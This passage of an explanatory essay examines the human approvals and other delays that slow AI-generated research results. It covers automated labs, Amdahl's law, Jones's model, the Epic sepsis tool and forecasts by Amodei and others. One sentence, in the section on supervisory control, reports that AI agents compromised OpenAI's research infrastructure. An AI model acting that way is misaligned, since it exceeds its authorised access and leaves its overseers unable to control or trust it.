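# Human approval and judgement in automated research: what slows AI-generated results, and whether people can be removed from scientific decisions

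## From an AI-generated result to its use: the approvals on the way

In automated research, artificial intelligence (AI) systems carry out most of the steps, such as forming hypotheses, running analyses or experiments, and writing up the results. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes in *Research acceleration* (2026) an internal system that carries out well-defined AI research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has built a loop in which AI proposes hypotheses about yeast, designs experiments, instructs robots and uses the measurements to refine the next questions, according to *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* in The Brighter Side of News.

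Such systems mostly produce candidate results: claims, designs, molecules or proofs that nobody has yet tested or checked to the standard of their field. A validated result has passed those tests, so others may rely on it. The difference mattered for A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in California that became known for a 2023 paper in *Nature* reporting that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that a correction followed after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

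A candidate result must pass a series of approvals by people or institutions before it can be used. AI systems now produce candidates faster than people can take them through these steps, so the approvals could become the bottleneck. Some of the delay protects patients and the public, some has no protective benefit, and some would remain despite any reform or automation.

### Who has to say yes

The first approval is the choice of what to test. A research team, the head of a programme or a funder makes this choice, guided mostly by custom and the organisation's own budget rules, and seldom by law. The choice gets harder as hypotheses become easier to generate, because testing them does not get cheaper. The Chalmers system produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses involving 16 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and the researchers selected hypotheses about five of those amino acids for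 testing. Google's Co-Scientist is a system in which AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. Experts also chose which of its proposals received laboratory time, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

The next step is ethics and safety review, which the law regulates much more heavily. United States federal rules require an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants, to approve most federally funded research on people and most trials of new drugs. European Union law also requires ethical review of drug trials. Many universities extend the requirement to all their research on people through their own policies, so projects that involve no patients can also need approval. For example, Yamada, Lange and colleagues obtained approval from a university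 ethics board, and permission from the conference organisers, before submitting AI-written papers to human reviewers (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026).

Safety review of the apparatus falls partly under law, which covers hazards such as radioactive material, and partly under a laboratory's own rules, which cover much of the rest. The Russian-language report *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026) says that people at Chalmers checked the experiment plans for safety before the robots ran them. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the designers of AutoLabs, a system that turns a scientist's goals into robot instructions, list human review before execution among their safeguards, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*.

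The experiment is mostly work, but it often requires an approval too, because someone has to allocate time on the instrument. At a large shared facility, such as a particle accelerator, a committee usually does this by ranking proposals under the facility's rules.

Peer review follows if the researchers want to publish in a journal or at a conference. Other researchers in the field read the manuscript and advise an editor or a programme committee, who decides whether to accept it. Peer review is a strong professional custom because universities and funders consider publications when they hire and award grants, but a company may build a product on a finding it never publishes. Publication also does not turn a candidate result into a validated one, as the A-Lab paper showed.

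Regulatory approval is the step that people outside science know best, but it applies to a minority of results. A company cannot legally sell a new medicine until a government agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, has approved it based on evidence that it is safe and works. The agency must also give permission earlier, before the successive phases of trials in people can begin. Aircraft and nuclear reactors need comparable approval, but a theorem or a discovery about yeast does not.

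The last approval comes from the people and organisations that would use the result. A doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug, a hospital whether to buy a device, an insurer whether to pay for a treatment, and an engineer whether to specify a new alloy. Professional guidelines and technical standards influence these decisions. The law usually permits adoption but rarely requires it. The spread of a result through organisations and society is called diffusion, and there is no single decision-maker to whom people could complain about it.

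The approvals do not always come in this order. A drug company may file with the regulator before its trial appears in a journal, and surgeons can adopt a new technique without any regulator's approval. In software research, the sequence can be much shorter. OpenAI's own staff decide what to work on, which findings deserve more effort, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. One company therefore gives most of the approvals that a new drug would need from half a dozen bodies.

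### Four kinds of delay

"It takes ten years" describes a delay poorly, because those years may consist of different things that need different remedies.

Physical or biological time is how long the process under study takes. The Chalmers yeast cultures grew for about 20 hours. According to Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a drought-resistant crop needs one or more growing seasons in varied climates, and a treatment for a chronic disease needs years of follow-up. Robots can produce more results per month by running many experiments in parallel, but they do not shorten any one reaction. An AI-driven system from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40 percent compared with an earlier benchmark, according to Scientific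 American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Similarly, enrolling more patients in a trial of five-year survival makes the result more reliable, but the trial still needs five years of follow-up.

A result sits untouched in a queue while the instrument, reviewer or committee it needs is busy. Queues grow when results become easier to generate but the capacity to handle them stays the same. Suppose an office can handle 100 files a month and receives 120. The backlog grows by 20 files a month, so after a year a new file waits behind 240 others for more than two months, even though the reviewers have not become slower or more cautious. More staff or instruments would shorten the wait, as would filtering out weak submissions.

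Recruiting patients for trials can also cause delays, because people with the right illness who are willing to take part are scarce, and money alone may not be enough to find them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI could make these delays worse, because the more closely a treatment fits a particular kind of patient, the fewer such patients there are to enrol.

The decision itself also takes time, starting when somebody opens the file. Reviewers read, ask for missing data, argue and weigh risks. Faster analysis could most obviously shorten this stage, but haste could also do the most harm here, because this is when a reviewer would notice a problem. Outsiders can't tell this time from time spent in a queue. A paper that has been "under review" for eight months may have had only two days of anyone's attention.

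Practice takes time to change even after approval. Staff need training, hospitals and factories replace equipment when the old equipment wears out, and people give up habits slowly. A regulator that halved its decision time would not shorten this delay.

For any delay, it helps to ask whether doubling the responsible body's staff and equipment would shorten it. Doubling them would shorten or eliminate a queue, but the yeast would still take 20 hours.

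### Approving, watching and answering

The phrase "human in the loop" often covers three different relations between people and an automated process. In the strict sense, it means that the process cannot continue until a person has approved or chosen something. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for people who take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. The looser sense does not specify whether the process has to wait for a person, which is what matters for speed.

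*HLER* (2026), a system for economics research, stops at gates where researchers select promising hypotheses, evaluate intermediate results and decide whether a manuscript is worth pursuing. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, put similar gates between the stages of their research system, which sends projects with insufficient evidence back to an earlier stage. Each gate adds the time the approver takes to decide, plus time waiting in a queue if the approver has other work.

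A person who monitors the process and can stop it is said to be "on the loop". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes this as supervisory control, in which people intervene as needed. It adds no delay until somebody intervenes. OpenAI intervened in July 2026, when it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down a service it used for training models. However, a team of agents can make thousands of decisions between two human checks, as DeBardeleben notes, so a supervisor may learn of a mistake too late to redirect the work.

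Finally, a person's role may be limited to taking responsibility for the outcome. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Reproducible Human-in-the-Loop Environmental Health Research* (2026) gives the human investigator complete responsibility for the scientific and ethical integrity of the work, on the grounds that an AI agent lacks independent judgement and accountability. The investigator also reviews the work at checkpoints, but the two duties can be separated. DeBardeleben wants a named institutional owner for every consequential action, even where no person chose the intermediate steps. Such responsibility does not necessarily slow the work, but a person who expects to be blamed may well insist on approving more of it.

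Many laboratories mix these arrangements. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg, 2026) describes an agent for a chemistry laboratory that chose measurements, interpreted the data and flagged failed experiments. People set limits for the whole campaign and did not approve each routine step within them, but any operation that changed the state of the laboratory required authorisation. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that requiring approval for every machine action may slow science without making it more reliable, and that the right degree of autonomy depends on demonstrated performance, uncertainty, and how serious and reversible an error would be. An approval step can also take time while checking very little. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention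 to what they approve.

Readers therefore learn little from a bare claim that a system has a human in the loop. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, records seven things about each one, including the points at which people step in, how its makers evaluated it, and what code and data they released.

### Ten thousand compositions and two instrument slots

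DeBardeleben gives a hypothetical example in which the delays occur one after another. A programme wants a material that survives an extreme environment. Teams of AI agents generate ten thousand candidate compositions and use simulations to cut them to forty. The programme chooses six for synthesis, but only two fit the instrument schedule. The measurements then need checking against calibration records, processing history and the models' assumptions before anyone can call a composition a success. A project leader may still have to choose between the candidate that would teach the programme most and the one that matters most to an urgent mission.

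The first simulation screen removes 99.6 percent of the candidates without anyone needing to review them, so the delay at this stage is computing time. But somebody decided earlier to trust the simulation as a filter, and that decision matters more than any later one in the campaign. If the simulation is wrong about some family of alloys, it rejects good materials and nobody finds out.

Choosing which six of the forty materials to make takes time. AI could shorten this step by preparing the comparison. DeBardeleben also proposes that each request for an experiment state which uncertainty it would resolve and how either result would change the campaign. Making the six materials then takes more time, because furnaces have to heat up and samples have to cool. If an ingredient is toxic or radioactive, a safety review must come first, which adds time in a queue and time for the reviewers to deliberate.

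The number of materials drops from six to two only because they have to queue for the instrument. Nobody judged the other four to be worse or more dangerous, and their wait protects no one. A second instrument would help a great deal. Better reasoning would help only a little, by packing the schedule more tightly or by showing that one of the four was not worth measuring.

After the measurements, which again cannot be rushed, the programme must decide what the evidence supports. DeBardeleben would give that decision to a separate review, so that a result does not enter the scientific record merely because a machine produced it. The project leader also needs time to decide, but the decision is of a different kind. Although more analysis can clarify what each option offers, the leader is choosing between aims, and the institution will bear the consequences.

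The example stops there, well before the material is used. An engineer who wanted to build with the winning material would need a supplier, design data and probably a revised technical standard. A reactor or an aircraft would also need a regulator's permission. Much of the time these steps take is spent changing practice. DeBardeleben does not say how long any stage takes, so we cannot tell from the example which delay would be longest in a real campaign. But even if the agents were ten times more productive, with a hundred thousand compositions at the start, only two materials would still reach the instrument.

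### Where the three views part

One view is that institutions will continue to set the pace. Narayanan takes this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk on work with Sayash Kapoor, and so expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. A second view is that capable AI will shorten the human steps too, because choosing what to test and checking the evidence are largely reasoning. A third is that people should keep making the decisions, even where that is slow, because somebody has to answer for the consequences.

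The first two views are forecasts and the third is a judgement about what ought to happen, so a person can hold the third together with either of the others. The forecasts disagree about how much of the total delay comes from reasoning, which AI can speed up, and how much comes from growth, queues and habit. They also disagree about whether institutions will hand their checks to machines once the machines check well. The second and third views disagree partly about whether a person's approval catches errors that would otherwise get through. They also disagree about whether accountability requires a person to approve each consequential step or only a named person to answer for the result afterwards.

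## The view that institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI to keep improving quickly but the world to change slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They wrote in their newsletter of the same name in September 2025 that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. The limits they describe lie outside the AI system, so an AI that redesigned itself would still face them.

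### Four stages and what slows them

Invention, in their usage, is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns a method into a product or application. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use it. Diffusion is the spread of adoption to more people, teams and firms, which sometimes happens only after firms reorganise or norms and laws change.

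In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on a given day. These figures are dated, but the distinction between having access to a tool and having rearranged one's work around it still matters.

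Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these applications used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression with a few hand-picked variables. They attribute much of this lag to safety, because testers cannot anticipate every condition a complicated model will meet in use. Rules for medical devices and, in Europe, the AI Act reinforce this caution.

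Learning is also slower when mistakes can cause harm. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, because a lost game harms nobody, whereas driverless cars needed two decades of similar trial and error on real roads. Organisations cause further delays. Much of what they know is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector or even each firm. Managers also need time to redesign the work, as factory owners did when they adopted electric power.

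The most relevant limit for research is the difficulty of experimenting on people. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires such experiments, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies "probably will not (and should not)" allow them to scale up rapidly for AI development. The words in brackets show that the forecast is partly a hope about what institutions will choose, and it fails if they choose otherwise.

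They also offer an explanation for why AI so often speeds up the wrong step. Earlier technology has already delivered most of the easy gains in a typical workflow, so the remaining bottleneck tends to be something better software can't remove, such as a regulation.

### The sepsis alarm

Their main medical example is a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection whose early symptoms are vague. Early detection matters because each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Epic, whose medical record software covers 54 percent of patients in the United States, built a model that recalculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. The model looked accurate in Epic's own tests.

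In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, but only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. More damagingly, it identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

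Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to a training variable that recorded whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. Physicians who prescribe them usually suspect an infection, so the model could score well in testing by detecting a decision a doctor had already made, which does not help a doctor who has yet to decide. A later study, University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), also suggests this, reporting that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

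The evidence is mixed. A researcher on the 2021 study said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis onset, based on billing codes, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that a study from MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University found that Epic's warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes.

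The case is an awkward example of slow diffusion, because hundreds of American hospitals were already using the model when Wong and colleagues published their check. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them on their own patients. The case is good evidence that hospitals should have been slow to adopt the model, but it is also evidence that they may not be slow without an effective approval step.

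The case also doesn't fit the complaint about complicated models very well. The first version was a form of regression, one of the simple techniques that Narayanan and Kapoor contrast with modern machine learning. Its problems came from the choice of variables and of what to predict. Epic's second version is more complex, and hospitals train it on their own data. In four health systems it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for the original in the 2021 study. The comparison is rough because the populations and definitions differ. The new version also still produced many false alarms, and its performance varied between institutions.

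The dates fit their view better, because finding out whether the second version was an improvement took longer than building it. Epic released that version in November 2022, 17 months after the critical study. The validation across four health systems, covering 227,091 hospital stays, followed more than three years later.

### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

Narayanan and Kapoor reason from how earlier technologies spread. DeBardeleben, in the Los Alamos paper with the ten thousand candidate materials, reaches a similar conclusion through a thought experiment that assumes much more capable AI than they do. He supposes that machines are better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer, and asks what would then limit science.

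His answer is what he calls the scarcity inversion. Hypotheses, software and analyses become plentiful, and four other things become the constraint.

Selection is the choice of which questions and proposals deserve resources. It happens first when a programme allocates computing effort, and again when it admits a few of the resulting proposals to a laboratory. A mistake in the first round does little harm, but one in the second wastes instrument time that can't be recovered. Ranking proposals one by one can also miss a false assumption they all share, because each may look plausible on its own. DeBardeleben would therefore reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the other projects.

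Physical access means contact with the world through experiment, measurement or observation. Automation reduces the work around a measurement, but it cannot supply a unique specimen on demand or recover a missed observation.

Validation establishes which claims the evidence supports and how strongly. Having AI models check one another helps less than it seems to, because models trained on similar data can agree on the same error.

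Institutions decide whether a finding justifies action, further spending or accepting a risk, and who answers for that decision. No ranking formula removes this choice, because the formula itself reflects a judgement about priorities, such as favouring informative experiments over urgent ones.

An obvious objection is that selection and validation consist largely of reasoning, so machines that reduce the effort of reasoning should reduce the effort of both. DeBardeleben raises this objection himself and calls it serious, but he replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something that inference cannot supply. A model cannot use a measurement that nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution.

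The reply works, but it concedes more than he acknowledges. Once machines can rank proposals and audit analyses well, validation is limited mostly by measurements, which depend on physical access, and selection mostly by the choice between aims, which is an institutional choice. The four scarcities then reduce to two, physical access and institutional choice. A measurement takes as long as the physics or biology requires. An authorisation has to come from an institution, but nothing in the argument shows that it has to take months, and a committee with a well-prepared file might give it in an afternoon.

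DeBardeleben does not extend the argument to pure mathematics and parts of computer science, where the problem, the candidate answers and the decisive checks can all exist inside a computer. One public table lists the largest known networks that satisfy each of 126 combinations of constraints. Between January and early October 2026, contributors set 192 new records across 80 of those entries. The new records coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search, although he does not claim that AI caused all of them, and contributors did not have to wait for instrument time.

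### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, puts a number on the idea of a bottleneck. If a fraction f of the work can go S times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

Suppose AI can accelerate 40 days of work in a 100-day project, so f = 0.4. If AI makes that work ten times faster, it takes 4 days and the whole project takes 64, a speed-up of 1.56 times. At 90 times faster, the project takes just over 60 days, a speed-up of 1.65 times. With unlimited acceleration, only the other 60 days remain, and the speed-up is 1/0.6, or 1.67 times. Going from 90 times faster to infinitely fast saves less than half a day.

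The answer therefore depends mostly on f, which people who apply the law to science usually guess. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests that AI could address perhaps 90 percent of what holds back pure mathematics, which allows a tenfold speed-up, and perhaps 30 percent of what holds back commercial aviation, which allows a speed-up of about 1.4 times. In aviation, people still have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators, retrain pilots and replace fleets.

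Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives a more pessimistic example from biomedical research. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent. Winning a grant alone takes 12 to 18 months. Ethics approvals, data agreements between universities, breeding mice and peer review add further delays, and clinical trials are slow and expensive.

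Blekhman does not treat the pace set by institutions as entirely fixed. Capable, a San Francisco startup, announced a laboratory that can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six modules in its platform is AI drug design. To cut the time, the company built its own animal facility, kept veterinarians on standby and obtained approval for its protocols in advance. The protocols still need approval, but experiments don't have to wait for it.

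Software offers a partial test of the arithmetic, since the field has few regulators and adopted AI early. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product that somebody has verified and will take responsibility for. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* cites research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. In an interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says each of the three parts makes up roughly a third of the work. If he is right, Amdahl's law caps the gain at 1.5 times even if writing code takes no time, and the observed gain of 1.3 times is fairly close to that cap. But lines of code are a poor measure of work, and releases vary in size, so the comparison shows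 only that the estimate is plausible.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AI will compress the other two layers too. One reason they give is that once every firm can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any firm a competitive advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. That may be true of companies selling software, but it applies poorly to research, where knowing whether a drug works is just as useful if every rival could have found out too. Their other reason is that societies can use law and professional norms to keep people accountable for what they deliver, which is again partly a recommendation.

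### Jones's model of research

Amdahl's law holds the slow part of the work fixed, but a laboratory that saves money on analysis can spend it on more technicians. The economist Benjamin Jones's (2025) model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* allows for such shifts in spending.

Jones treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A team divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the most progress. Three quantities determine how much AI helps: the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which Jones writes as θ (theta).

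θ describes how the outputs of the separate tasks combine into progress:

progress ∝ (average of output^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

With θ = 1 this is an ordinary average, so excellence at one task makes up for failure at another. As θ falls, the weakest tasks count for more, until at minus infinity the worst task alone determines the result. Jones's worked cases use θ = −1, the harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1 and one output grows without limit, the ordinary average does too, but the harmonic mean stays below 2.

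Jones sets the machines' starting share of research spending at one third, because wages make up around two thirds in statistics from the United States and other mostly rich countries. For infinitely capable machines and θ = −1, his results imply that progress per dollar rises by a factor of 1/u², where u is the share of present spending that goes to tasks those machines cannot do.

| What infinitely capable machines do | u | Gain if freed money cannot move (1/u) | Gain in Jones's model (1/u²) |
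|---|---|---|---|
| All the tasks machines do now | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Half the tasks machines do now | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All of them, plus 25 percent of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| All of them, plus 90 percent of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 | 225 |

The second row is included because AI cannot replace a telescope or a centrifuge. Even a factor of 1.44 would be a large gain if it lasted. Jones calculates that productivity growth of 2.6 percent a year, up from 1.8, would make living standards about 50 times higher after 150 years. At the old rate, they would be about 15 times higher.

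The square in the formula comes from the budget. In the first row, the machine tasks stop holding up the work, which gives a factor of 1.5, as in Amdahl's law. They also stop costing anything, so the team can spend 50% more on the human tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5 and a total of 2.25.

The second factor is doubtful for approvals. In the last row, the team has to put fifteen times as much human effort into each task that people still do. It can pay for that effort if the task is preparing samples, but not if the task is following up patients, and a company cannot hire extra regulators to read its own file. Where money cannot buy more effort on the remaining tasks, the third column is the better guide.

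The model leaves open how many tasks AI will do, so people on either side of the argument can use it. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool for analysis will conclude from the top two rows that institutions and experiments will keep setting the pace, while someone who expects AI to take over nine tenths of human research work will look at the bottom row and expect a revolution. Jones puts more emphasis on the share of tasks AI does than on how intelligent the machines are. With θ = −1, no amount of machine intelligence speeds up progress tenfold until AI takes over about half of what human researchers do. He expects the effect to vary by field, with enormous gains possible in pure mathematics or software design and modest ones in drug development or particle physics.

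Narayanan and Kapoor favour the top of the table, but with reservations. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends their framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that recursively improves itself. A footnote in the 2025 newsletter had already conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if such self-improvement succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the limits lie outside the AI system, because if they do, self-improvement should make little difference to them.

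### Three weak points in the numbers

Jones uses shares of spending, which can differ greatly from shares of calendar time. An ethics board may account for a tiny part of a project's cost and still delay it for months. If a step takes 1 percent of the money and 30 percent of the time, a calculation based on spending gives it almost no weight, while Amdahl's law with shares of time limits the speed-up to a factor of 3.3 until somebody shortens that step. Progress per dollar can also rise without any single result arriving sooner, as when a laboratory runs more experiments in parallel.

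Both calculations also use a fixed list of tasks. New tools can create new human work, as Jones acknowledges with an example from the economist Bronwyn Hall. Computing transformed central tasks in particle physics, yet people still perform a large share of the important ones. New tools can also remove work, as when a validated simulation rules out candidates that would otherwise have needed an experiment. Duraisamy accepts that the proportions may shift once AI crosses some threshold, which could make the speed-up much larger than he estimates.

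The value of θ may matter most. Jones takes −1 from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimates were negative in every field, with a median of about −1. This is evidence that bottlenecks exist, but it comes from differences between the people on research teams. A machine that can do several people's jobs, or reorganise the work so that a weak link no longer matters, may not combine with people the way they combine with each other. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This supports strong bottlenecks but doesn't give a value for θ.

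The results depend heavily on θ. With θ = −1/2, which Jones also considers, the first row of the table rises from 2.25 to about 3.4 and the last from 225 to 3,375. With bottlenecks as strong as the model permits, these values fall to 1.5 and 15. Jones suggests replacing the assumption with an experiment that varies how well people and machines perform each task leading to a chosen research outcome, and measures how the outcome responds.

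## The view that capable AI will shorten the human steps

People who hold the second view expect research to end up near the bottom row of Jones's table, where machines take over nine tenths of what human researchers do. The best-known version comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he forecasts that powerful AI would give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after it arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new instruments.

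Arguments for this view usually treat three claims as one: that better drugs need less testing, that a better reasoner needs fewer or shorter experiments, and that institutions loosen their procedures once the benefit is large and obvious. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some of the view's best-known proponents accept only one or two of them.

### Better drugs and smaller trials

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so a company needs a huge trial to show that it works, and the regulator then faces a difficult trade-off. A drug that works very well gets through faster. He gives the example of the COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months to approve and, he says, should arguably have taken about two.

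The statistics support him on the size of trials. Under the usual conventions (a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), a trial that compares two equal groups needs roughly

patients per group = 16 / d²

where d is the drug's effect on the average outcome divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs about 25.

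They support him much less on safety. If none of 25 treated patients suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as 11 percent. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 with the usual 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 patients, however well the drug works. After a small trial of an excellent drug, doctors would therefore still not know its rarer harms unless somebody had another reliable way to predict them or watched patients closely after approval.

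The claim also depends on AI producing drugs with large effects, not just more drugs. Amodei thinks this is likely but offers no trial results as evidence. The claim applies best to diseases with quick, unmistakable outcomes, such as acute infections, and worst to ageing, which he concedes plays out over decades. He adds in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timeframe without yet knowing they had done so.

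Amodei's medical forecast depends heavily on how long each attempt takes. He assumes that a drug takes about a year from start to finish, with many drugs developed in parallel and "a few tries" at each problem. At that pace, 5 to 10 years allows five to ten successive attempts. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline, which would allow only one attempt in the same period.

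The one-year figure has also been linked to an interview Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, attributes it to Amodei, but in the published transcript Patel supposes a year for the sake of argument. Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast".

### Thinking in place of testing

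Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a warning, so they have no interest in promising cures. But some readers hope that slow experiments would hold a dangerous AI back, and the book's online supplement replies to them under the heading *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

In their reply, Yudkowsky and Soares grant Amdahl's law, with the example of a shopping trip on which replacing a horse with a car leaves the hour in the shop unchanged. But they deny that the length of the slow step is fixed. They argue that a good enough reasoner may find the answer in old observations, or think of a faster test that is just as reliable. It can run many cruder tests at once, or combine several experiments and untangle the messy data afterwards. It can also skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best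 guesses is true.

Their historical example is the Human Genome Project. They say it was expected to take 15 years and $3 billion but finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and that improved methods and equipment allowed most of the genome to be mapped in the last two years. The project did finish early, but its fastest progress came sooner than they say. It announced a working draft of roughly 90 percent of the genome in June 2000, almost three years before it declared the work complete. Competition also drove the pace, since a private company, Celera, had entered the race in 1998. The 2003 sequence still lacked about 8 percent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not resolve, and scientists did not publish a gapless version until 2022.

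The project is still good evidence that people can make a slow measurement fast. But sequencing is unusually easy to speed up, because laboratories can split a genome into pieces and read them on many machines at once. They also don't have to wait for a patient's disease to progress or for a regulator to approve the sequence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Einstein, saying that his general theory of relativity waited eight years for a test on new data without holding up science. The wait was three and a half years, from November 1915, when Einstein completed the theory, to the eclipse of May 1919, when astronomers tested it. Eight years is about right only if counted from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of how far the sun bends starlight. That prediction was half the correct value, and he corrected it by reasoning, before anyone had measured the effect. The correction supports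 their argument better than the example they give. But the error is also a warning, because even Einstein had a wrong answer for four years that only a measurement or a better theory could expose.

Amodei makes a similar case from biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or equipment. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Scientists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

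He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one, although both require at least 100 years of progress per calendar year. The difference is that experiments and new hardware take a minimum time and need a certain number of repetitions, however clever the experimenter. Running many projects in parallel can make up for that delay over a decade, but not within a single year.

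Amodei's description of biology also shows why Einstein's example applies poorly to medicine. Einstein could work from a few clean observations because a few equations govern the whole phenomenon he studied. In biology, Amodei writes, clear data that isolate one effect are always scarce, and the complexity of human metabolism makes it hard to change one part predictably. The claim that thinking can replace testing fits mathematics and software best, then fields with trustworthy simulations, such as parts of materials science, and it fits the study of long-term effects on people least.

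For drugs, someone also has to persuade a regulator that the substitute is good enough. Amodei wants agencies to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dose, comparison groups built from existing data instead of newly recruited patients, and new surrogate endpoints (measurements such as bone density that stand in for outcomes such as fractures). *AI in Medicine* (2026), a commentary from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, supports a larger role for AI evidence but wants models tested against the outcomes of real patients, "not merely against other models". That condition is sensible, and it means that nobody can rely on the AI evidence until there are patient results to test the models against. The wait may be short where old trials already supply those results, but a new kind of therapy may have no old trials to use.

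### A century of progress that could leave medicine out

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse predict a similar compression for technology as a whole. They think that once AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress is more likely than not to happen in a decade, unless the world agrees to slow AI down.

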